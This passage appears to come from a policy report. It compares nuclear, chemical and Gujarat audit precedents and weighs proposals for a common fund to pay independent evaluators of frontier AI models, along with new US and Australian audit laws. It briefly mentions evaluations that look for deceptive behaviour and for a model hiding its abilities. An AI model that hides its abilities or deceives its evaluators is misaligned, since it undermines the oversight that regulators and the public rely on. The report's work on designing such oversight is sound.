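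The plants pay for INPO, and utilities also lend it workers. It has 300 staff and about 60 workers on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). The loans presumably give utilities a reason to take part, because their engineers return having seen how other plants solve their problems.

INPO inspects each plant, gives it a numerical grade and keeps the grade confidential. Chief executives hear the criticism of their plants in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, and the industry's collective insurer considers the grade when it sets a plant's insurance costs. In slides on why INPO works, its former chief executive, James Ellis, listed insurance rates and industry pressure among the things that hold plants to account. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible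 to get insurance. The grade can cost a utility money even though it is secret, but the public can't use it to compare plants or check whether INPO has been fair.

The industry oversees INPO through a board made up entirely of utility executives. It gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. In its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed specific safety problems.

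Accounts differ on where INPO's influence comes from. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits chief executives' involvement and harsh private reviews, and plays down federal authority. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Rees gave more weight to the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Both explanations can be true, because a chief executive who knows that INPO could go to the regulator has more reason to listen in a private meeting. Rees's explanation fits the other evidence better, because peer pressure without a regulator behind it achieved little in the chemical industry.

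INPO's record looks impressive. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Camacho reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding, and that MIT research from 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Safer operation also saves members money, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to INPO executive Jeff Place.

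However, it's hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and a reactor that runs more of the time isn't necessarily safer. Researchers also have no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly all the companies in a concentrated industry tend to adopt such a programme at once.

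INPO now has a free-rider problem. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, although several others said they might. One start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. An accident at a start-up could hurt the utilities that have paid for INPO for decades. The NRC's chair has also justified plans for fewer federal inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right that the threat of NRC action helps make INPO effective, fewer inspections could weaken that threat.

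### Responsible Care and its members

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

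Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the pollution-prevention requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled a member for falling short.

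King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and then added up each plant's weighted emissions.

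Large plants emit more, so King and Lenox estimated each plant's expected emissions, *E*\*, from its number of employees, *s*, by comparing it with plants in the same line of business and year: *E*\* = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*². A plant's score depends on the gap between its actual emissions, *E*, and *E*\*, and is positive if the plant emits more than expected for its size. Each company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

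As Olson's theory suggests, the companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But they were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business.

Membership didn't appear to make companies cleaner. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no sign of a benefit. The industry cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing outside attention to them.

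These results have several weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and the statistical models explained little of the variation in improvement. Emissions also don't measure other subjects in the codes, such as emergency preparation. The biggest weakness is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems were the most likely to join, members might have improved slowly anyway.

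Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed that difficulty using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons for a company to join that were unrelated to the plant under study. For example, local pressure to clean up a factory in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care but wouldn't directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. In an earlier draft with a somewhat smaller sample, they found that members' plants did no better on average than equivalent plants outside the programme. In some of their estimates, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9% relative to the others.

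### How a label can shelter weak performers

King and Lenox describe Responsible Care as a possible "smoke screen". Without a common programme, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn from the differences. When all members display the same label, a careless company looks like a careful one. After an accident, it can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

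Suppose an AI testing body gives every member the same safety badge and checks nothing. Joining costs $1 million. The badge is worth $2 million to a careful developer, which already has a good record to show customers, and $5 million to a careless one, which doesn't. Both join, with the careful developer gaining $1 million and the careless one $4 million. If customers become suspicious and the badge loses 60% of its value, it is worth $800,000 to the careful developer, which leaves because joining costs more than that. The careless one still gains $1 million, so it stays. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the terms of membership attract the members a group least wants.

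Inspection can reverse the result. If the body made members fix serious faults, and the repairs would cost the careless developer $6 million, the original badge would no longer be worth the expense. The developer would have to stay out or become safer, and customers could learn something about its safety from whether it joined.

Responsible Care did attract dirtier companies, but King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join. Clean companies may have stayed partly because the label still protected members' reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry had a self-regulatory programme. Together with the pollution studies, this suggests that a programme may give its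 members what they want without reducing the harm that worried the public.

The trade association required outside certification from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed small effects. The audits may also have checked the wrong thing, because confirming that a company follows a management code doesn't confirm that it pollutes less.

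King later concluded that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from government or campaign groups, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Certification provided impartial checks without that outside pressure.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

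In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year they began paying by accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

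Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Suspiciously many of their readings were just below it. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, the table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

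The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the gap came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

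The factories that cut pollution were mainly the worst polluters, which also faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants closer to the limit changed little, and the share of readings within it barely rose. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution where factories had reason to fear the regulator's response.

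The trial is the best evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company under audit. But it can't isolate the effect of paying auditors from a pool, because every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The reforms also depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have favoured lenient ones even though the pool paid the fees. If auditors had received a higher fee with nobody checking their work, they could have taken the extra money and carried on as before. Reported pollution did jump when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that this reform had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

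The pool also differed from the shared fund in the five-developer example because it consisted of money raised for the study, so the trial provides no evidence that companies would pay into such a fund. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they considered these figures far from definitive.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

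The three precedents differ in several conditions that could affect whether shared inspection would work for AI.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Responsible Care | Gujarat trial | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 27 INPO members in an earlier count | About 180 members in the late 1990s | 473 plants | A handful |
| Common reputation | Strong | Strong | Not studied | Partial |
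| Agreed measurements | Shared performance data and grades | Public emissions data, but no required cuts | Legal limits for each pollutant | Few, and tests date quickly |
| Insurers | Consider INPO's grade | No formal role in the codes | No role | No mutual insurance |
| Regulator able to punish | Can shut a plant | Didn't enforce the codes | Can close plants and cut off utilities | Some powers, but not tied to test results |

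AI developers most resemble the nuclear industry in how few companies there are, which should make a laggard easy to notice. But regulation limited competition between utilities, as King and Lenox note, so the utilities could teach one another without losing many customers. OpenAI's customers can switch to Anthropic, and both companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals, so they would find it much harder than utilities do to lend each other inspectors.

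AI developers' reputations are also less closely tied. A customer who loses faith in one chatbot can buy another, so a modest accident at one developer might help its competitors. But a disaster serious enough to bring strict limits on all advanced models would hurt all developers. The attack on Hugging Face may have had a milder effect on the whole industry, since companies that had no part in it also promised the White House to use outside auditors. That promise had other causes too, including Amodei's call for slower development.

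Measurement is a harder problem. In Gujarat, a second team could usually return to the same chimney or drain within a couple of weeks and compare its reading with a legal limit. A saved AI model is in one way easier to recheck, because it doesn't change between visits. But a second team with better tools may find abilities the first team missed, and no one has set a legal limit on hacking ability. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the emissions data that King and Lenox used to compare members with non-members without needing the companies' permission.

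Assigning evaluators at random would also be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and they offered to do more audits than the reformed system needed. AI has only a few specialist evaluators, and a fund couldn't sensibly pick at random between a biosecurity group and one that studies deception. The fund could still choose the evaluator itself instead of leaving the choice to the developer.

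Insurance gives nuclear utilities a financial reason, which AI developers lack, to care about each other's grades. No American law makes developers pay for one another's accidents, so one developer's bad grade wouldn't raise the others' expected bills. A commercial insurer could ask for a test report before covering a developer, but it would have little history of losses to base a price on.

As for punishment, the US government showed with Anthropic's Fable 5 that it could take a leading model out of use, but it hasn't tied that power to a shared inspector's findings. SAFA would start without government oversight, so it would be closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. Officials could make it more like INPO without running it themselves if they agreed in advance to investigate any developer it reported to them, and had the legal power to act on what they found.

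## Proposals to make developers pay into a common fund

The pool of money in the Gujarat study came from the study itself, but a permanent fund for AI testing would need a permanent source. Since 2023, researchers have published three proposals under which developers would provide some or all of the money. Legislators have begun to require outside audits, but developers can comply without paying into a fund.

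### Three designs for a fund

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a body whose members would include developers and evaluators. They feared a race to the bottom if developers could choose their own evaluators. The consortium could instead assign each evaluation to the organisations best at it, fix the price, and certify only a few organisations for each kind of risk so that they had to compete on quality. It might also hide from a developer which organisation had judged its model, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that this would work in such a small field.

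They were much less definite about money, and called it "unclear" how anyone would fund the consortium. Evaluators could charge developers fees and pass some of the money on as dues. Governments could subsidise the work, but might then threaten to cut the subsidy. Another option is to copy CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states pay in proportion to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Some of CERN's biggest payers have sought influence to match their contributions, mostly without success. In an AI consortium, developers might not vote, since the proposal would let organisations with a conflict of interest be members without taking part in decisions.

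Two years later, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets, in this case mainly data centres and chips. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and supply the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The Assessment Fund would then select and pay the assessors, and rotate those who had worked with a single company for too long.

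An independent non-profit would run the fund, taking advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie cited the Meridian Institute's management of the Forum's fund as a precedent, but Meridian had announced its closure the month before. They didn't say who would receive the assessors' findings or what would happen to a company that refused to pay. They proposed no legal duty to contribute, so a company that refused would presumably face only some embarrassment.

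*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) contains the most detailed plan. It calls for legislation requiring companies to pay in advance. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. Each fee would depend on the expected workload, based on factors such as how many model families a company has, how much they have changed and how complex the assessment is.

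To win an assignment, an IVO would submit a plan setting out the question, its methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would first rule out bids that were technically weak or insecure, then compare prices. The developer could object that an IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose the replacement. The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work, and the amount wouldn't depend on what the IVO found. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so they couldn't affect its later decisions.

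| | 2023 consortium | 2025 AI Assessment Fund | 2026 compulsory fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Undecided: developers' fees, government money or both | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, plus donations | Compulsory fee based on workload, with a sliding scale |
| Who governs | Members, perhaps with no vote for those with a conflict of interest | Independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society | Separate administrator; a public body approves its budget and fees |
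| Who picks the evaluator | Possibly the consortium | The fund | A committee engaged by the administrator |
| Who receives the findings | Not settled, but other developers and evaluators would get warnings of dangerous abilities | Not specified | The developer and oversight body in full; regulators and courts where needed; a short statement for the public |
| What happens to a non-payer | Nothing, unless governments make certified evaluation compulsory | Not specified | Legal enforcement, with no specific penalty proposed |

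Only the 2026 plan deals directly with financial free-riding. It would also set aside part of the fund for reusable testing methods, training and new evaluators, which developers that hire their own assessors have little reason to pay for. Another part would be reserved for repeat tests and accident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Kalkar and colleagues don't estimate the total cost or say how much each part should get.

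The proposed workload fee has a weakness that a fee based on a percentage of spending avoids. If a major update costs more to assess than a minor one, a developer can save money by describing a major update as minor. The administrator would need enough technical knowledge to dispute that description. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they come from the profession that the fund would pay. Developers will probably point this out, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

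### What 0.05% would raise

Koivula and Tlaie put leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. A contribution of 0.05% would therefore have been between $9.5 million and $50 million per company, which they compared to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company.

Capital spending has since risen a lot. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in total in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At 0.05%, the four would pay about $363 million, more than 36 times CAISI's annual budget and about 30 times the $12 million listed for the AI Safety Fund in the Forum's annual report. If Meta spent $145 billion, its highest estimate, it would owe $72.5 million, slightly more than all the commitments METR raised in its record six months.

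The $363 million is an upper figure, because Koivula and Tlaie meant to count only spending on general-purpose AI. Data centres also run other companies' websites and databases, and Amazon buys warehouses and delivery equipment. The four would pay about $181 million if half of the total was for general-purpose AI, and about $91 million if a quarter was. Somebody would have to decide how to divide the cost of a data centre used for both kinds of work. A company that made this decision itself would have a reason to understate the share spent on AI, since that would reduce its payment.

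A charge based on capital spending also misses developers that rent their computing, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do. If a cloud company spends $20 billion on a data centre and rents all of it to a developer, the cloud company owes $10 million and the developer owes nothing. The cloud company might recover the money by raising the rent, but a long contract might prevent that. Charging both companies would charge twice for the same chips.

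A fairer base might be the amount of computing that each developer uses to train and run its models, no matter who owns the machines. Several recent laws already use a similar measure, the number of calculations that went into training a model, to determine which companies are covered. The fund could also charge a share of AI revenue, as FINRA does with brokers' revenue. But Google could then reduce its bill by giving AI away inside a search engine that earns money from advertising. Developers will find some way to reduce their bills under any base, but a mixture of two or three would make this harder.

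None of this matters much if payment is voluntary. At the 30-cent return in the five-developer example, Meta would get back $21.75 million of its $72.5 million, so it would be nearly $51 million better off if it refused to pay. That is a much stronger incentive to refuse than the Frontier Model Forum's small membership fee creates.

### Fees that companies already have to pay

Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, as a warning about financial dependence. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies.

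The PCAOB gets most of its money from "accounting support fees", which public companies and broker-dealers must pay by law. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and fees. Each company's fee depends on its market value, so it can't bargain over its share, and the smallest companies pay nothing. The PCAOB can take legal action over an unpaid fee. Its rules also generally stop an auditor from signing a clean opinion for a company that is behind on its payments. A listed company can hardly do without that opinion, so losing it would be far worse than paying the fee.

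The PCAOB's fees are a good precedent for collecting money but not for assigning evaluators. They pay for inspecting auditors, while each company still hires and pays an auditor of its own choice. An AI levy could similarly pay a small team to recheck some of the evaluators' work, while developers continued to choose their evaluators. That would cost less than paying for every evaluation and need fewer experts, but an evaluator would still have a reason to please its client between inspections. Kalkar and colleagues want both a fund that assigns the work and an oversight body that rechecks a sample of it.

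American drug review is closer to a fund that pays for the evaluation itself. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their clinical trials. The companies run the trials, but FDA staff examine the results and decide whether to approve the drug. A company that dislikes a decision can't take its application and fee to a more lenient agency.

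The extra reviewers helped the FDA clear its backlog, and approvals became faster. But critics argue that the fees have made the agency dependent on the industry as a whole. Fees now pay for most of the drug review programme, and the law that authorises them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with drug companies over what the companies will get in return, including review deadlines. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency could lose many of its reviewers, so it has a strong reason to reach a deal that the companies like.

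In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Defenders of the fees can also point out that a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it.

Developers could collectively put the same pressure on an AI fund, since they release models every few months and would all like quick reviews. Congress could reduce this pressure by making the levy permanent, like the PCAOB's fee, and by keeping review deadlines out of any funding negotiations. Kalkar and colleagues would also require a reserve, which could keep evaluators working during a dispute.

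Without a law, a company can still bind itself to fund an independent body for a limited time. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, to be spent over six years, for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta couldn't take that money back after an unwelcome ruling. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust, so each new request for money could threaten its independence. A trust for AI testing would have the same problem unless the first payment was large enough to fund the testing permanently.

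### Laws that require an audit

Requiring developers to pay for audits through a common fund would stop them from choosing their own auditors, which an audit requirement alone does not do. The main measures in the United States and Australia are at different stages, and none is known to include a common fund for evaluations.

| Measure | Status | Outside evaluation | Choice and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
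| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Compulsory every year from 2028 | Developer chooses and pays |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Voluntary | No developer has to hire an IVO |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Compulsory every six months for the largest developers | Licensed IVOs compete; no common fund announced |
| Australian AI Standards | Announced November 2026; no draft law | Developers must allow it | Not announced |

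Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The bill's audit rules apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The first audits are due in 2028.

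The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is still issuer-pays, with some useful limits. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether it would rule out a firm such as Accenture, which has a large consulting business connected with Anthropic. The developer can also hire a different auditor the next year.

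The Act gives the auditor a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, a right that neither METR nor AISI has. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises or to take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain its redactions as far as it safely can. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

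But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including the safety framework the developer wrote for itself, and doesn't have to test the model. Certification under Responsible Care had a similar limit. The Illinois audit could work better, because the developer's framework must cover how it assesses catastrophic risks, and the auditor must report it if they find that nobody ran the promised tests.

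The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, a developer could skip it once, pay the maximum fine and still save $4 million. The bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the fine.

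Kalkar and colleagues explain that California's SB 813 allows the state's Government Operations Agency to recognise organisations as IVOs if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Neither law makes developers contribute to a fund, but a fund would need a public list of qualified evaluators before it could assign any work.

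Connecticut's pilot programme will approve up to five IVOs, and a developer whose system passes an IVO's evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because developers that skip the evaluation don't get that evidence. It might also encourage developers to choose the most lenient IVO.

Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess whether the largest developers were controlling catastrophic risks. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this kind of verification, describes the plan as a competitive market in which the government can revoke a bad verifier's licence.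 Competition could improve the tests if developers want credible results. It could weaken them if developers choose the verifiers and mostly want to pass, as competition among credit rating agencies weakened ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

OpenAI supports the requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published a framework in October that calls for independent audits before release. But senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

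Australia announced its plan on 10 November, the same day it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. Frontier model developers that want to operate in the country would have to allow independent evaluation, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on those that didn't. The government hasn't published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the companies it would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government could still have the regulator choose the evaluators and recover the cost from developers.

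### Small developers and the threat to leave

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement". Its director, Jeremy Kudon, told legislators that start-ups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The $500 million threshold largely addresses this objection for now. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the law will cover only a handful of developers at first, though more could cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

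A fund could cost a growing company less than an audit requirement. Suppose each evaluation costs $5 million. Under the Illinois rule, a developer that has just passed the threshold would pay the full amount. If it instead paid 0.05% of $2 billion in capital spending, it would contribute $1 million and larger companies would cover the other $4 million. Meta and Google would have the strongest reason to object to the fee. The smaller developer's staff would still have to spend time on the evaluation.

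Developers might also threaten to move, but that threat is weak when the rule depends on where a company sells its products. The Illinois Act defines a developer by its computing and revenue and has no exemption for one based elsewhere. NPR Illinois reported that legislators estimate Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer would lose many customers by avoiding all three. Australia has less leverage because it is a much smaller market and a company could delay a release there.

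A company could escape a levy on data centres more easily than one on sales, by building its next data centre in another country. But at a rate of 0.05%, moving a $10 billion project would save only $5 million, and differences in electricity prices and taxes would usually matter more. Duplicate levies are a more serious worry. If ten governments each charged 0.05% of a company's worldwide spending, a company that spent $100 billion would owe $500 million, much of it for repeating the same tests. Governments could avoid this by charging only for the share of business done in their own country and accepting one another's test results.

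### Who might capture the fund

Developers can influence a fund without having seats on its board. They can lobby the legislature that sets the levy, supply most of the technical advice and hire the fund's best staff. Koivula and Tlaie would also have the Frontier Model Forum convene the founders, so the companies under assessment might write the first rules. The 2026 plan, as written, is better protected from developers' influence, because companies could give technical advice on what evaluators should bid for but couldn't vote on who gets the work.

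Developers' influence over what counts as a failure would be harder to prevent. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants officials to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Even an honest, securely funded evaluator can't achieve much if nobody has to respond to its warnings before then.

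Evaluators could capture the fund too. They would benefit from a bigger levy, more frequent assessments and rules that kept out new competitors. Many also belong to the same schools of thought about AI risk as the developers' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce a "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues propose giving grants to newcomers and barring IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. A fund that relied on a few trusted specialists might be more competent at first, but it would probably keep paying for tests of the dangers those specialists already had in mind.

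### Too few people to spend the money on

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would have private firms make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. He may be right about checking whether a company followed its own procedures, since accountants already do that sort of work. But few of them could judge whether a model was hiding its abilities.

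A fund would need a large but not absurd number of specialists. Leading developers each release a model about every two months, so five would release about 30 a year. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two years of one person's work. If every release needed three teams of that size, to cover biology, hacking and deceptive behaviour, the fund would need 180 full-time evaluators, more than three times METR's staff.

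At an assumed $500,000 each, those 180 people would cost $90 million a year, about a quarter of the $363 million that a 0.05% levy might raise. A 0.0125% levy would cover them. For the next few years, the 0.05% levy could therefore raise more than the fund could sensibly spend on evaluations, and the surplus might just push up the pay of people who already do this work. The surplus would be better spent on training new evaluators, although they would also need practice on real models, which only developers can provide.

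The Illinois sponsors allowed some time for this by moving the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028, and the final version keeps the later date for audits. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as the methods improve, starting with what an overseer can already check, such as technical expertise and quality control. They also suggest a professional certificate for evaluators, with regular retesting. There is still no agreement on what the test should cover or who should run it.

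## Do private benefits explain why developers take part?

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, and the new laws don't appear to make developers pay into a common fund. So almost all the money and access developers have given to shared testing so far has been voluntary. In the five-developer example, a contribution makes sense only if it also brings the developer a private benefit worth more than $2.8 million. Developers seldom explain their motives, and when they do, they have reason to give the most flattering one. But a company that wants to impress customers should behave differently from one that wants to placate a regulator, and some of that behaviour is public.

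### What each motive would lead developers to do

Credibility, regulatory goodwill, expertise and influence over rules all benefit the company. A company may also take part because its leaders or employees think shared testing is right, or fear what will happen without it. In the example, each dollar returns 30 cents to the developer that pays it and gives the other four a total of $1.20. A chief executive who values a dollar of benefit to others at more than about 58 cents would pay even without those private benefits.

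The table gives the behaviour we would expect if each motive were the main one.

| Main motive | Who joins | When | What they contribute | What they let evaluators publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility with customers, investors and insurers | Developers that sell to cautious businesses | Before large sales, funding rounds or insurance renewals | Tests of the products they sell | Clear results that buyers can compare |
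| Regulatory goodwill | Developers that officials are watching | When a stricter law looks likely | Whatever officials ask for | Less to the public than to officials |
| Expertise | Developers with gaps in their own testing | Early enough to fix faults | Deep access and staff time | Little, since a private report is enough |
| Conviction or staff pressure | Developers whose leaders or staff fear the technology | After resignations or alarming results | More than customers or officials demand | Unflattering findings as well as good ones |
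| Influence over rules | Large developers with smaller or open-model rivals | While officials or industry bodies are writing the rules | Drafts, staff and money for standards | Standards and methods, but not their own failures |

Most developers probably have several of these motives at once. The best clue to their motives may be what they let evaluators publish, because a company has little reason other than conviction to welcome a public report that makes it look bad.

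### Which developers keep their promises

Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, nearly all of them in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about 76% of the time and resolved their disagreements with their colleagues.

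The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies 40.7%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. Both gaps mostly reflect the same six companies, because the July group was the six Forum members plus a start-up, Inflection. Inflection scored only 36.7%, which suggests that signing early doesn't matter much by itself. But this is weak evidence, because Inflection is a single company and lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

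Forum members are also large, have plenty of staff to write public reports, and had to show a safety record before they could join. Their high scores therefore don't prove that membership made them more careful. Nobody scored the companies before they signed the commitments, so the study can't show whether signing changed what they did.

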